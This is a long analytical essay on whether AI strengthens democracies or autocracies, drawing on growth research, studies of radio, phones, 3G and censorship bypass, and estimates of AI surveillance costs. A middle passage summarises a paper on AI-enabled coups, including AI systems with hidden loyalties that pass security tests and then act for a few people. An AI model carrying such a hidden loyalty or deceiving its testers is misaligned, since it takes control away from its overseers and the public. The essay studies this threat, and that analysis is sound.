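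*Democracy Does Cause Growth* opens with the most common objection to its thesis, China's rapid growth under one-party rule. The paper's finding is an average across 175 countries, so one fast-growing autocracy doesn't refute it. But China is the only autocracy close to the lead in AI, so the typical autocracy's poor record on schools and investment matters little for that rivalry. The growth studies are more relevant to the many other countries that will buy AI and need educated workers and trusted institutions to use it well.

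### AI in citizens' hands

The economist Lionel Page argues in *AI and democracy: friend or foe?* (2026) that AI could make voters harder to fool. Checking a politician's claim, or comparing it with what he said three years ago, takes time and expertise that most voters lack. If an AI agent can do this in seconds, politicians who expect to be checked have a reason to make fewer dubious claims.

Page cites an experiment with around 3,000 participants, in which people who investigated political questions with AI became better at distinguishing true information from false. Their gains were similar to those from an ordinary internet search, which suggests that AI can inform voters, but not yet that it does so better than existing tools. He also describes a 2016 Brazilian project, *Operação Serenata de Amor*, whose software, Rosie, searches the expense claims of members of parliament for suspicious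 entries and publishes them. Rosie works because Brazil lets citizens see and question the claims, which a closed autocracy could keep secret.

Alex Gladstein describes how AI agents help activists under authoritarian rule in *How AI Agents Are Empowering Human-Rights Defenders* (Journal of Democracy, 2026). He says the turning point was OpenClaw, free software released to wide attention in January 2026 that lets users run a personal AI agent with the model of their choice. A dissident can ask it in plain language to build a website, research a subject or plan a campaign. Gladstein says work that once took weeks or months now takes minutes or hours, and jobs that cost tens of thousands can now cost ten or a hundred dollars. The Human Rights Foundation, an American advocacy group, set up a training program, Agent Camp, to teach human-rights defenders to use such tools.

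Many AI services run on a company's computers, where the company can record or block what an activist does. By May 2026, Gladstein reports, a chatbot could run entirely on an iPhone. This would avoid the company's control and make AI harder for a government to cut off. However, a model small enough for a phone is much weaker than the largest ones, and police who seize the phone may get the activist's plans. Gladstein is describing his own organization's program, and he offers no evidence yet that it has weakened a regime.

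Feldstein and Joshi (2026), in *The Disruptive Politics of AI*, see hope in Hungary, where exposure of corruption and new channels outside state-controlled media helped voters remove a powerful incumbent, and in Nepal and Bangladesh, where young protesters with smartphones forced leaders from office. These cases are better evidence about phones and social media than about AI. Cheaper technology also helps governments. The average score on the paper's measure of digital repression rose from 0.12 in 2021 to 0.16 in 2025, and Feldstein and Joshi attribute much of the rise to AI, which poorer states can increasingly afford.

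Amodei's hopes for citizens go further than Page's or Gladstein's. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he argues that repressive governments survive partly by preventing common knowledge, so that many people may oppose the ruler without being sure that others do. Srđa Popović, who helped topple Slobodan Milošević in Serbia, has written about ways to break that isolation and rally people against a dictator. Amodei imagines a superhuman AI version of Popović "in everyone's pocket". He also expects better health and education to make authoritarian leaders less appealing.

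Amodei argued that AI could favor democracies only if a coalition of them first led in powerful AI and then provided AI services that autocrats could not block or monitor. He saw no strong reason to think that AI inherently favors democracy, and said people would "have to fight for" that outcome. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he warned that several uses of powerful AI inherently tend to favor autocracies.

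His two essays are connected by the question of who enforces a dictator's orders. Popović's methods work by persuading people, including police and soldiers, to stop cooperating. An AI adviser could make protesters far better at this, but there would be no police or soldiers to persuade if the ruler's enforcers were machines.

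## The case that institutions decide, not the technology

In Amodei's two essays, the same technology helps protesters organize and replaces the police who face them. Other writers conclude from such contrasts that AI has no political direction of its own. They argue that a country's courts, parties, security services and press determine what its government does with AI, so the same software can entrench a ruler in one country and expose him in another. The neuroscientist Nicholas Wright told Axios in 2018 that AI did not clearly favor either system, because democracies and autocracies had both put radical new technologies to use before. He still thought autocracies might gain a lot, and in a 2018 passage that Page quotes, he expected AI to offer them "a plausible alternative to liberal democracy". But he told Axios that whether they could afford that much control was "still just a bet".

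The argument now comes in two versions. The amplification view holds that AI strengthens the kind of government a state already has. The control view holds that whether a state is a democracy or an autocracy matters less than who commands its AI, and that a few people could use AI against everyone else in any country. The two views differ on how safe an established democracy is.

### AI as an amplifier

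The idea of amplification comes from research on computers and the internet. Agre (2002), in *Real-Time Politics*, argued that people adopt a new technology to pursue goals their institutions have already given them. The internet "changes nothing on its own", he wrote, but it can strengthen existing forces. He drew partly on a 1982 study of American local governments by James Danziger and three colleagues, who combined surveys with on-site observation. They found that political contests shaped how governments set up their computers, and that the computers generally left the distribution of power unchanged.

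Agre accepted that technology changes politics. In one of his examples, opinion research in American elections became cheaper, and both parties could target voters in the middle more precisely, which pushed contests toward near-ties like the 2000 presidential election. The same research helped parties that controlled redistricting to draw safe seats, so few congressional districts stayed competitive. Cheaper research thus strengthened two opposite tendencies, and the result in any district depended largely on who drew the map. Agre called the question of the internet's overall effect on politics "ill-posed" because nobody has enough information to add up so many different uses.

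Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument about AI in *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, written for the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO). They argue that AI's effects depend on a state's capacity, the strength of its civil society and how the state adopts the technology.

Carrozza and her coauthors think consolidated autocracies gain less from AI than people fear. China should be the best case for AI-enabled control, yet counts of protests there have kept rising. Cameras make it harder to organize, but they don't resolve grievances such as unpaid wages and seized land. When censors delete a popular post, the deletion can alert readers that something has happened. People who know the state is watching them may also trust it less, and lower trust is associated with more protest. China's controls also rely on neighborhood committees,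 local officials and community police stations, which have long been part of everyday life. Carrozza and her coauthors conclude only that AI has not given such regimes total control, not that it has weakened them.

In their view, fakes and disinformation endanger established democracies, but they also endanger autocracies, which depend on a kind of trust too, whether in their ideology, their ruling party or the credibility of their threats.

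They worry most about the states in between. China spent decades building its surveillance system, but a government that could never have built one can now buy key parts ready-made. Dictatorships like Myanmar's are interested in such systems, and so are the governments of Indonesia, Sri Lanka and the Philippines. The equipment may also outlast the government that bought it. Once officials have connected a facial recognition network to the national identity database, removing it is politically and practically difficult, so a fairly restrained government can leave it to a ruthless successor. For countries already moving toward autocracy, Carrozza and her coauthors judge AI "on balance more enabling than constraining".

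This last argument fits poorly with the idea of amplification. If AI only strengthened what a state could already do, China would gain the most and weak states the least. A ready-made surveillance system gives a weak state something it lacked, so the purchase amplifies the ruler's ambition. But a government without China's committees and police stations could own the cameras and still be unable to act on what they record. The danger to states in between therefore depends on how far AI can replace people and organization. Carrozza and her coauthors name interested governments but do not identify a country that became an autocracy because of such a purchase.

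Feldstein and Joshi also describe the spread of AI to weaker states, which they call the "democratization" of repression. In 2021 a small number of repressive states, led by China, accounted for most use of AI for repression. The technology has since spread widely as advanced models have become much cheaper to run, and security officers can use it to search messages, bank records, location data and drone footage. Feldstein and Joshi see gains for citizens too, in closed systems as well as open ones, because rulers now find it much harder to hide corruption.

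Their scores for digital repression only partly support the PRIO analysis. Repression intensified in China, Russia, North Korea, Turkmenistan and Myanmar, but it also rose in countries that had historically scored low, including the United States, Argentina and Italy. Increases at both ends of the scale look more like a general rise than one concentrated in the states in between. But the scores measure what governments do, and a regime can repress more without becoming more secure. The timing also doesn't show that AI was responsible. In the United States, Congress was constraining the president less by 2025, which could raise the score regardless of the tools the government used.

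### The people who control the AI

The control view grew out of Glasius's objection, in *Taking off the blinkers* (2018), that political scientists could call a whole state democratic or authoritarian but had little to say about authoritarian behavior by an elected government. She proposed studying authoritarian practices, meaning patterns of action that sabotage accountability to the people under someone's control by denying them information or silencing them. A single political lie does not qualify, but a false claim repeated by a president, his spokesman and a senior adviser can. So can Hungary's 2010 media law, which let a government-controlled board impose crippling fines on broadcasters. *Illiberal and Authoritarian Practices in the Digital Sphere* (2018) applied the idea to the US National Security Agency's mass collection of data, which voters could not judge while it was secret.

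Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, extended the approach to AI. They followed six government and police systems through ten stages, from the first idea to procurement, testing, oversight and current use:

- a network of license-plate cameras in the United States
- facial recognition vans in Britain
- software to detect welfare fraud in Amsterdam
- an Israeli military system for identifying targets in Gaza
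- the police platform that China uses against Uyghurs in Xinjiang
- a facial recognition payment system in the Moscow metro

They found similar features assisting authoritarian practices in democracies and autocracies, though in different combinations, where they had expected the features to differ greatly. Governments reused administrative data for policing, laws exempted security agencies or did not cover the technology, and staff ignored the checks they were supposed to make. Moscow's police used the metro system to find people who had protested, and had detained 141 by 2022. American police must log a reason for searching license-plate records, but many enter one too vague to audit.

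None of this required very capable AI. The Xinjiang platform collects data with advanced computer vision, but simple rules determine whom the police detain. Sania and her coauthors therefore blame choices about design and use more than the power of the models, and think the danger already exists.

Their findings do not show that regime type is unimportant. They looked only for features that enable authoritarianism and left the ones that restrain it for later work, so they could easily find the same dangers everywhere and miss differences in protection. They also caution that six systems of such different size and purpose support no general conclusion. Bernard (2026), in *Researchers Detail How AI Systems Can Enable Authoritarianism*, noticed a pattern by regime in their results. Information control and preemptive repression appeared in the Chinese and Russian systems, while safeguards that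 existed mostly on paper were more of a concern in the American and Israeli ones. Only Amsterdam formally dismantled its system, after audits found bias. The Israeli system is reportedly out of use, and the other four are expanding. One case is little to go on, but it suggests that a democratic city can still abandon a tool when the evidence goes against it.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar take the control view much further in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a Forethought paper about AI that surpasses people at most tasks. Like Amodei, they start from rulers' dependence on other people, which has kept coups very rare in established democracies. The paper describes three ways in which AI could remove this protection:

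1. A head of government or a military commander replaces officials and soldiers with AI systems that are loyal only to him.
2. The leaders of an AI project build a secret loyalty into their systems. Military robots might pass every security test and then carry out a coup once the army has deployed them.
3. A few people in a government or company keep the best AI for themselves. They use its abilities in weapons design, hacking, persuasion and strategy to gain power until nobody can stop them.

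All three could happen in a democracy or a dictatorship. Gunitsky (2026), in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, describes how AI could let autocrats monitor or replace subordinates they distrust. That would address one threat but give more power to whoever maintains the system.

Davidson and his coauthors argue that a coup could require only a person who wants power and an AI that obeys them, so their remedies concern access to AI. They want developers to enforce rules against helping with coups and to audit systems for secret loyalties. They also want several institutions to have the most capable models, and governments to buy AI for critical functions from more than one supplier. The argument is a forecast, because today's AI cannot run an army or a ministry. Its weakest point is the assumption that institutions would hand over so much to AI before anyone demanded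 safeguards.

Companies raise similar concerns. NOTUS's opinion article *Is AI Good for Democracy* warns that a few firms could control what people learn about politics and, if AI agents replace human workers on a large scale, could also control the economy. Page's hopes for better-informed voters depend on AI agents serving the people who use them, and on competition and transparency limiting companies' influence over what the agents tell them.

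The control view thus challenges the idea that existing institutions decide the outcome. Courts restrain a president because officials obey court orders, and AI staff loyal to the president alone might not. If Davidson and his coauthors are right, a long democratic tradition will protect a country only if it produces rules about who may instruct, inspect and copy the most powerful AI.

### How to tell the positions apart

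The positions make different predictions about the same countries:

| Position | Stable autocracies | Countries in between | Established democracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI favors autocracies | Last longer | More become autocracies | Lose ground, or backslide |
| AI favors democracies | Govern worse, and rulers may lose control of their AI | Citizens gain on their governments | Adopt AI better and correct its mistakes |
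| AI amplifies existing institutions | Change little | Change most, in the direction they were already heading | Change little |
| Control of AI decides | Become safer for whoever controls the AI, who may not be the ruler | Depend on how few people control the AI | Become vulnerable if few people control the AI |

To test the amplification view, a researcher could compare countries that bought similar systems at about the same time but whose courts and media differed in strength. If the view is right, the countries should diverge afterwards. If repression rose equally in all of them, or if consolidated autocracies gained the most, the view would be wrong.

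Testing the control view would mean comparing countries of the same regime type. Leaders should find the strongest AI harder to abuse where many institutions can inspect and use it than where a few people control it. Nobody can run that test on powerful AI yet, but researchers could check whether independent audits of today's systems predict abuse better than regime type does.

### Whether "it depends" is an answer

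Critics can object that the amplification view explains any outcome, because its defenders can call a government's institutions weak if repression grows after it buys AI and strong if repression doesn't grow. This objection is fair when researchers judge the institutions after seeing the outcome. It is much weaker when they use ratings from before the purchase, such as V-Dem's, and say in advance which countries they expect to change.

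A more damaging objection is that institutions can matter a great deal even while AI shifts the odds for every country. Suppose that each year 2 percent of autocracies become democracies and 1 percent of democracies become autocracies. In the long run, two-thirds of countries would be democracies. If AI cut the first figure to 1 percent and left democracies as stable as before, the democratic share would gradually fall to one-half. Institutions might still determine which countries changed, and a researcher who studied any one of them could correctly conclude that local conditions had decided the outcome.

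Freese (2026) argues in *AI Does Not Need to Be Fascist to Serve Fascism* that a technology without political convictions can still make some forms of power easier to exercise than others, so the useful question is which ones. This is compatible with Agre's model, since he expected the internet to strengthen some forces more than others.

Defenders of the amplification view can reply that an average is a poor guide for a government deciding whether to license exports of facial recognition, or a foundation deciding where to support journalists, because both need to know which countries are at risk. The model also suggests where a real break might come. According to the Nautilus Institute's *The Dynamics of Policy in a Networked World*, something new is most likely to appear when a technology strengthens one side of an established balance until the balance fails. Svolik's bargain between a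 dictator and his allies is such a balance, and AI that reads every general's messages strengthens the dictator without making it easier for the generals to plot.

The reply gives the view some content, but AI could still favor one side overall. The PRIO researchers themselves think AI helps rulers on balance in countries that are already becoming autocracies. The states in between, which V-Dem classes as electoral democracies and electoral autocracies, made up 113 of its 179 countries at the end of 2025 and held about 65 percent of the world's people. Many of them are not sliding toward autocracy. But if AI speeds up the slide in those that are and does little elsewhere, the number of autocracies will grow, even though institutions decided the outcome in every case.

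## What earlier information technologies did to regimes

Agre expected computer networks to strengthen whatever forces were already at work. From the 1980s to the early 2010s, many politicians and commentators instead predicted that the newest information technology would weaken dictators. Economists have since measured how several of these technologies affected votes, protests and trust in government.

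### Predictions that technology would free people

George Shultz, Ronald Reagan's secretary of state, said in a 1986 speech (published by the State Department's historians as *Address by Secretary of State Shultz*) that television let people see how others lived in distant countries and invited comparison. He thought dictators' economies would fall behind if they kept computers and modern communications out, but that they would lose control if they let them in. Reagan said in London in June 1989 that the "David of the microchip" would bring down the "Goliath of totalitarianism". Communist governments fell across Eastern Europe that autumn, though few of their citizens had owned a computer.

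Bill Clinton applied the idea to China. In a speech on March 8, 2000, reproduced in the *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (2000), he argued for trade with China as it prepared to join the World Trade Organization. CFR Education's *Primary Sources from Post-Cold War Engagement with China* calls the speech the clearest statement of his theory that economic integration would make China politically freer over time. Clinton joked that controlling the internet was like trying to nail Jell-O to the wall.

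China escaped Shultz's dilemma by letting the technology in and filtering it. The Great Firewall, which blocks foreign websites, has operated since 2003. *The Impact of Media Censorship* (Chen and Yang, 2018) reports that the firewall blocked 9 of the world's 20 most popular news sites in the mid-2010s. Chinese companies offered substitutes for much of the blocked content, and by 2017 the ten most visited websites in China were all domestic. Most people could shop, chat and do business online without ever encountering a blocked site.

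The optimism revived around 2010, when the political scientist Larry Diamond popularized the phrase "liberation technology". A year later, protesters who had organized partly through social media helped bring down the rulers of Tunisia, Egypt, Libya and Yemen. But Evgeny Morozov, a writer from Belarus, argued in *The Net Delusion* (2011) that the internet also makes propaganda and surveillance cheaper, and that most users would rather be entertained than join a movement. In 2020, Kendall-Taylor, Frantz and Wright wrote in "The Digital Dictators", an article in *Foreign Affairs*, that the early hopes had "proved naive".

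Anecdotes cannot settle the argument because places that get a new technology early tend to be richer and more urban than places that get it late, and cities have more protests anyway. The best studies therefore compare places where access to the technology differed for reasons unrelated to politics, such as hills that block a radio signal or lightning that damages phone masts.

### Radio in Weimar and Nazi Germany

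*Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) studies German radio under the Weimar government and then under the Nazis. Until 1929 the stations mostly broadcast music, lectures and other nonpolitical programs. When nationalists campaigned that year for a referendum to renounce the Treaty of Versailles, the Weimar government added political news that favored its own side and gave the Nazis and Communists no airtime. Hitler gained control of the stations when he became chancellor on January 30, 1933.

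Adena and her coauthors used each transmitter's location and power, and the surrounding terrain, to calculate how well each locality could receive radio broadcasts. They compared how the Nazi vote changed in places with good and poor reception. Radio reduced the Nazi vote while the Weimar government controlled it. The Nazis won 18.2 percent of the vote in September 1930, and would have won an estimated 22.3 percent without radio. In March 1933, after five weeks of Nazi broadcasting, they won 43.9 percent, against an estimated 41.0 percent without it. By that estimate, the broadcasts account for about a quarter of the party's gain since the November 1932 election.

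Radio was one of several causes. Before the March vote the Nazis also arrested Communist leaders and attacked Social Democratic meetings. Later, under the full dictatorship, Jews were more likely to be denounced and deported where radio reception was better, and more people there wrote antisemitic letters to a Nazi newspaper. This effect was strongest in places with a long history of antisemitism, which the study measures partly by the pogroms of 1348 to 1350. Where antisemitism had historically been weak, the broadcasts reduced deportations and letters.

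The Weimar government kept extremists off the air by controlling what radio stations could say about politics, and Hitler gained that control when he became chancellor. Carrozza and her coauthors see the same danger in surveillance cameras. Unlike radio sets, phones and social networks let users reach one another, which turned out to matter a great deal for protest.

### Phones, social networks and protest

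Marco Manacorda and Andrea Tesei tested the idea of liberation technology with data from Africa for 1998 to 2012, and summarize the results in *Liberation Technology* (Microeconomic Insights). They combined detailed maps of 2G coverage, which carries calls and texts but very little internet, with the locations of protests in news reports. Coverage spread more slowly where lightning struck more often, because power surges damage the equipment. Lightning was unrelated to protest before phones could have reached an area, so the later difference in protest between areas with more and less lightning probably came from the phones.

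Phones increased protest only when the economy was doing badly. When growth fell by about four percentage points, protests per person rose by 8 to 23 percent more in areas with full phone coverage than in areas with none. The effect was stronger in nondemocratic countries and where the state controlled the traditional media. Manacorda and Tesei estimate from survey data that about half of the effect came from better information and half from better coordination.

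In December 2011, a fraudulent parliamentary election in Russia set off protests that took the government by surprise. *Social media and protest participation* (Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova, 2023) examines whether VKontakte (VK), the country's dominant social network, contributed to the protests. The study covers 625 Russian cities, 133 of which had a demonstration on the first weekend after the vote.

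VK's early history made it possible to test this. Pavel Durov founded it in 2006 while he was a student at Saint Petersburg State University, and at first people could join only by invitation through a student forum he had created. His fellow students signed up and then drew in friends and relatives at home. As a result, cities that happened to send more students to the university in Durov's years still had more VK users in 2011. Sending more students a few years earlier or later had no such effect.

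A 10 percent increase in a city's users of VK, a Russian social network, raised the chance of a protest by 4.6 percentage points and the number of protesters by 19 percent. VK use in 2011 did not predict which cities had protested before the network existed, for example at the end of the Soviet period, so it is unlikely that VK simply caught on in rebellious places. The three economists later corrected mistakes in two control variables, and the results held.

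VK mainly helped people who were already unhappy find each other and agree on when and where to protest. It does not seem to have turned people against the government. Its political content was on average neutral or favorable to the authorities, and the government, if anything, won more votes in cities with more users. Protests were also smaller in cities where users were divided between VK and Facebook, as one would expect if the network mattered because it connected people. Amodei's hope that AI could break the isolation of a dictator's opponents relies on the same mechanism.

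The protests did not remove Vladimir Putin, who returned to the presidency in 2012. Enikolopov and colleagues warn that a government that expects social media to increase protest could censor posts about collective action or flood the network with its own posts. Durov left VK in 2014, saying he had refused to give the security service data on Ukrainian protest organizers, and businessmen on good terms with the Kremlin ended up owning the company.

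### Mobile internet and trust in government

3G mobile networks let people browse the web and watch video on their phones. In *3G Internet and Confidence in Government*, Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya (2019) matched the spread of 3G with Gallup surveys of 840,537 people in 116 countries between 2008 and 2017. They compared regions of the same country that got 3G at different times, and checked the result using lightning strikes, as Manacorda and Tesei had done. Approval of the government began to fall only when 3G arrived.

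Over the decade, 3G reached an additional 39 percent of the people in an average region. This lowered confidence in the national government by 2.5 percentage points, from an average of 51 percent. The share of people who thought the government was corrupt rose by 1.4 points, from 77 percent. According to FREE Policy Briefs' *Political Implications of the Rise of Mobile Broadband Internet* (2021), approval fell by as much as it does after a 2.2-point rise in national unemployment.

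Confidence in government fell only in countries that did not censor the internet. 3G brought more people online in censoring countries too, so the difference probably came from what people could read there. Among countries with an open internet, the fall was larger where the state controlled newspapers and television, because phones gave people there their first independent news. In the least corrupt countries, such as Denmark and Switzerland, 3G raised approval of the government. People with 3G were also quicker to notice real scandals, including those in the Panama Papers, a 2016 leak about offshore companies.

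The contrast could look sharper than it is, because countries that censor the internet differ from others in many ways and people who live under censorship may be afraid to criticize the government to a pollster. Still, the finding fits Christopher Walker's argument in *The World Has Become Flatter for Authoritarian Regimes* (Journal of Democracy, 2023) that autocracies can now monitor their people in minute detail while preventing them from monitoring the government.

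Democracy is working as intended when an elected government loses votes because people learn of its corruption. The European results are less reassuring. In 102 parliamentary elections in 33 democracies, the decade's expansion of 3G reduced the governing parties' vote share by 4.7 percentage points in an average region. Right-wing populists gained 4.6 points and left-wing populists 3.6, while other opposition parties gained nothing. Turnout fell by 2 points. Populists who were already in government also lost votes, so voters seem to have been angry at whoever held power. Guriev and colleagues did not test whether the populists who gained went on to weaken courts or the press, so their results do not show whether 3G caused democratic backsliding.

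### What happens when people can get past the censors

If censorship protects autocracies from the internet, a way around it should weaken them. Chen and Yang tested this in Beijing between 2015 and 2017. They randomly assigned 1,800 university students to either the ordinary censored internet or 18 months of free software that bypassed the Great Firewall. For the first four months, they also encouraged some students with newsletters about foreign news sites, followed by quizzes with small cash rewards.

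Free access to software for bypassing internet censorship in China had almost no effect by itself. Nearly half the students never used the software, and according to Stanford SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, fewer than 5 percent read foreign news without encouragement. Students who were encouraged went from spending almost no time on the Chinese edition of *The New York Times* to about 5.6 minutes a week, and they kept reading after the rewards ended. At the end of the experiment, about 23 percent of the newly exposed students paid for access themselves.

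Reading uncensored news taught the students about events that the censors had hidden, such as the 2014 protests in Hong Kong, and led them to expect slower economic growth. It also lowered their reported trust in the government by 21.3 percent. They became more likely to plan to study abroad, but no more likely to plan to protest. When one student learned about a censored event, a roommate's chance of correctly answering a quiz question about it rose by 12.7 percentage points, which is too little for news to spread far by itself.

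Chen and Yang put these numbers into a simple model of the student population. In the model, censorship survived even when many more students had free access, but if every student also received encouragement, enough of them would read foreign news for the whole population to become informed. By this account, the Great Firewall works mainly because people do not know what they are missing, and it would be fragile if something made them curious. But the government already shuts off some cheaper bypass software during the national legislature's annual meeting, and it could presumably respond by doing so for longer.

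This result supports Morozov more than Clinton. But it comes from young, educated people in one city, and people under other censoring governments may want foreign news more, especially where the economy is failing.

### Do digital tools keep dictators in power longer?

These experiments measure votes, protests and opinions, not how long regimes last. The best-known figures on regime survival come from *Digital Repression in Autocracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright 2020). The typical dictatorship governed for about ten years between 1946 and 2000 and for almost 25 years after 2000, when digital technology began to spread worldwide. In their *Foreign Affairs* article, the same three political scientists concluded that digital autocracies had become "far more durable" than earlier ones.

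The comparison cannot show that digital tools caused the change, because much else changed at the same time:

- The end of the Cold War deprived many weak dictatorships of a foreign patron, and those that survived into the 2000s had already come through a hard test.
- Coups became much rarer after 2000, and blocking websites does little to stop a general.
- Some dictators changed their methods. An essay from the Carnegie Corporation, an American foundation, describes a shift from rule by fear to rule by "spin", in which a dictator depends less on open intimidation.
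- Many of the surviving regimes were old before they had any digital tools. China's dates from 1949 and North Korea's from 1948.

The timing is a problem too, because the Great Firewall began operating only in 2003 and few other governments had anything like it. Causation could also run the other way, since a secure and wealthy regime has more money and time to build a censorship system.

Frantz and colleagues studied autocracies from 2001 to 2017 using an index of digital repression. The index combined experts' ratings of six practices: censoring, monitoring and shutting down social media, filtering and shutting down the internet, and creating state-controlled alternatives to social media. When a regime's score rose by one unit, slightly more than the usual spread between regimes, the chance of any protest the following year fell by 4 to 6 percentage points, from a baseline of 58 percent.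 The number of protests also fell. Over time, the effect on whether protests happened weakened, while the effect on their number grew. Governments may have become worse at preventing a first protest but better at keeping it from growing into a movement.

Regimes that increased digital repression also tortured and killed more opponents, probably because they could use surveillance to identify whom to seize. In Egypt, security services infected dissidents' phones with spyware, and reports link the operation to the arrest of at least 33 opposition figures.

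The evidence on survival is weaker. Across regimes, a one-unit higher score went with a yearly chance of collapse about 1.3 percentage points lower, against a baseline of 3.7 percent. If real, that effect would be large, since at a constant yearly risk it would raise a regime's average lifespan from 27 years to about 42. But the estimate was not statistically significant under two other standard methods, and the effect on survival was close to zero when the researchers looked at how regimes fared after increasing their own digital repression. The working paper accordingly draws much more cautious conclusions than the magazine article.

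A null result from 41 collapses does not prove that digital repression fails, because rulers probably tighten controls when they feel threatened, which would make the controls look less useful than they are. Protest is also only one way for a regime to fall. Of the 44 regimes that fell between 2000 and 2017, 19 lost power through elections, though many of those elections followed mass protests.

Individual cases are just as hard to interpret. Cambodia's government responded to protests after the fraudulent 2013 election by blocking Facebook for a time, closing internet cafés and setting up a "Cyber War Team". Protests fell from 36 in 2014 to one in 2017, but the government also used force against the protesters, and in 2017 a court dissolved the main opposition party. Tunisia's dictatorship, by contrast, had the third-highest average score on the index, behind only North Korea and Turkmenistan,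 yet it was the first to fall in the Arab Spring.

### Early gains, later adaptation

These studies fit a rough sequence. A new technology helps protesters while the government is unprepared, and the government then learns to filter it, monitor it, buy the company that runs it, or imprison people for using it. Phones increased protest in Africa when coverage was new, and VK did so in Russia before the Kremlin had taken much interest in it. Tunisia has gone through the whole sequence. It became a democracy after 2011, but its president seized sweeping powers in 2021 and issued a cybercrime law, Decree Law 54, in 2022. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that the law punishes spreading "false news" online with up to ten years in prison, and that the authorities have used it against journalists and bloggers. Carnegie sees the law as part of a wider trend of governments using cybercrime legislation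 against their critics.

The sequence is only a plausible reading of separate studies, since none of them follows one country from its first gains to its later losses. Radio does not fit it, because the state controlled the German stations from the start and the advantage went to whoever ran the state. China does not fit either, because it built its filters before the internet had produced a major protest movement. Governments have not won permanently. Bangladesh's government cut off the internet during the protests of July 2024 and fell within weeks.

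Two conditions explain the results better than the age of the technology. One is whether the government controls what people can read or hear, which determined the effect of radio in Germany and of 3G across the world. The other is whether the technology lets people reach each other, which accounted for about half of the effect of phones in Africa and apparently most of VK's effect in Russia. This is close to Agre's view, but many autocracies can sustain censorship, while an open society has to live with whatever the internet does to trust. If that imbalance persists, information technology will tend to reduce support for democratic governments more than for governments that censor.

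### Why AI may not repeat the pattern

In the 2000s, software could not interpret the messages that networks carried, so censors needed lists of banned words and large numbers of people to read whatever the lists missed. *AI in an iron grip*, published by The Insider, an investigative outlet that covers Russia, describes how Chinese users evaded this censorship. To avoid the banned word for "harmonization", a euphemism for censorship, they wrote "river crab", which sounds almost the same in Chinese. Others turned their text into an image and flipped it upside down. Only human moderators could catch these tricks. According to the article, Chinese censors have since trained neural networks to recognize context, sarcasm and upside-down text, and now need people mainly to supervise the systems and judge the most sensitive cases.

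This weakens Shultz's dilemma further. When Iran's government faced mass protests in November 2019, it shut down the internet nationwide, which also stops businesses and banks. A government with software that can pick out dangerous messages can leave everything else running. The Insider does not report how many messages the new filters miss, so nobody outside the companies can tell how much better they are than the old ones.

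AI also differs from phones and VK in what it offers citizens. A chatbot gives users information or advice but does not connect them to thousands of others who feel the same way, and connection was what mattered most in Russia. The AI agents that Gladstein describes may still help activists coordinate, but their effect on protest could be quite different from a social network's, and no study as large as those on phones has measured it yet. AI may also be less likely to take governments by surprise. Russia's rulers had not prepared for VK in 2011, whereas governments were already using AI for surveillance before chatbots became popular.

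The strongest reason to expect AI to affect regimes differently is that it depends on hardware that is hard to get. Radios and phones became cheap enough for almost anyone to own, and almost any government could block a website. Large AI systems need advanced chips, which few companies can make. The United States has restricted sales of these chips to China since 2022. The Insider judges that among today's autocracies, only China has the chips, data and models to build an AI surveillance system by itself. Russia has about 15 million video cameras, but by May 2026 it had connected only about 7 percent of them to AI. Its security service, the FSB, also commissioned software to scan the media and forecast protests, but the contractor never delivered a working version.

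Scarcity slows down poorer autocracies, but it also keeps the most capable systems from protesters, although they could afford the same phones as the police. The scarcity may not last. China's tech companies are investing heavily in Huawei's chips, and smugglers have used front companies in Southeast Asia to get around the American restrictions. According to The Insider, if Huawei can produce enough chips, China could sell other autocracies complete surveillance systems that need no Western license.

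## What AI surveillance costs and whether it prevents unrest

Whether AI surveillance keeps more autocrats in power depends on how its cost compares with that of the people it replaces, and on how much unrest it prevents. The costs are fairly easy to estimate, but the effect on unrest is much harder to measure, partly because governments that use AI surveillance also censor news of protests.

### What it costs to read everything

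East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, monitored the population mostly by hand. According to the BStU, the archive that opened the Stasi's files to the public, it had 91,015 full-time employees and 189,000 informants by 1988. DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008) gives the same number of informants for 1989, the year the Berlin Wall fell. East Germany had about 16.4 million people, so roughly one in 59 worked for the Stasi. At that ratio, China would need about 24 million employees and informants.

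Stasi officers inspected mail, eavesdropped, broke into apartments and intimidated dissidents. Language models can now do much of the reading and listening. Suppose a government wanted a model to read every word that a billion adults speak:

| Step | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Words one adult speaks in a day | A common estimate from recordings of daily life | 16,000 |
| Tokens, the word fragments that models process | 1.25 per word | 20,000 |
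| Tokens for everyone | One billion adults | 20 trillion a day |
| Cost of reading them | 10 cents per million tokens | $2 million a day, or about $730 million a year |

Existing data centers could handle this much text. China's National Data Administration reported that the country's AI services were processing more than 30 trillion tokens a day in June 2025.

The price is the least certain number in the table. Companies were selling small models at about ten cents per million tokens in 2025, but the best models can cost fifty times as much. If instructions, second readings and written summaries multiplied the bill by ten, it would be about $7 billion a year. China's public security budget, which includes ordinary policing, courts and prisons, is roughly 1.4 trillion yuan a year, or about $200 billion. Even $7 billion would be less than 4 percent of that.

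Speech costs more to monitor than text because software has to transcribe it first. At 150 words a minute, a person who speaks 16,000 words a day produces a little under two hours of audio. If transcription cost four cents an hour, near the bottom of commercial prices in 2025, transcribing a billion people would cost about $26 billion a year. That is 35 times the cost of reading the transcripts, though a government running its own software would pay less. Text messages and social media posts need no transcription, so they are the obvious things to monitor first.

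Security services appear to have begun using general-purpose models. Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report* (2026) describes Anthropic's September 2026 disclosure that it had disrupted a suspected intelligence operation that was aligned with the Chinese government and misused its Claude models. In the same month, Hong Kong announced plans for an AI-powered "City Brain".

### Collecting, storing and acting on it

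These estimates assume that the government already has recordings of what everyone says. Phones have microphones, but a government would have to break into hundreds of millions of them or force companies to let it in. Amodei thinks powerful AI could break into them. Until then, a government needs equipment in the right place to know what people do away from their phones. Human Rights in China's *HRIC Weekly Brief* (2026) describes a Tibet Watch study of police tenders, which found that the authorities had deployed drone fleets across Tibet for "stability maintenance", especially in areas prone to protest.

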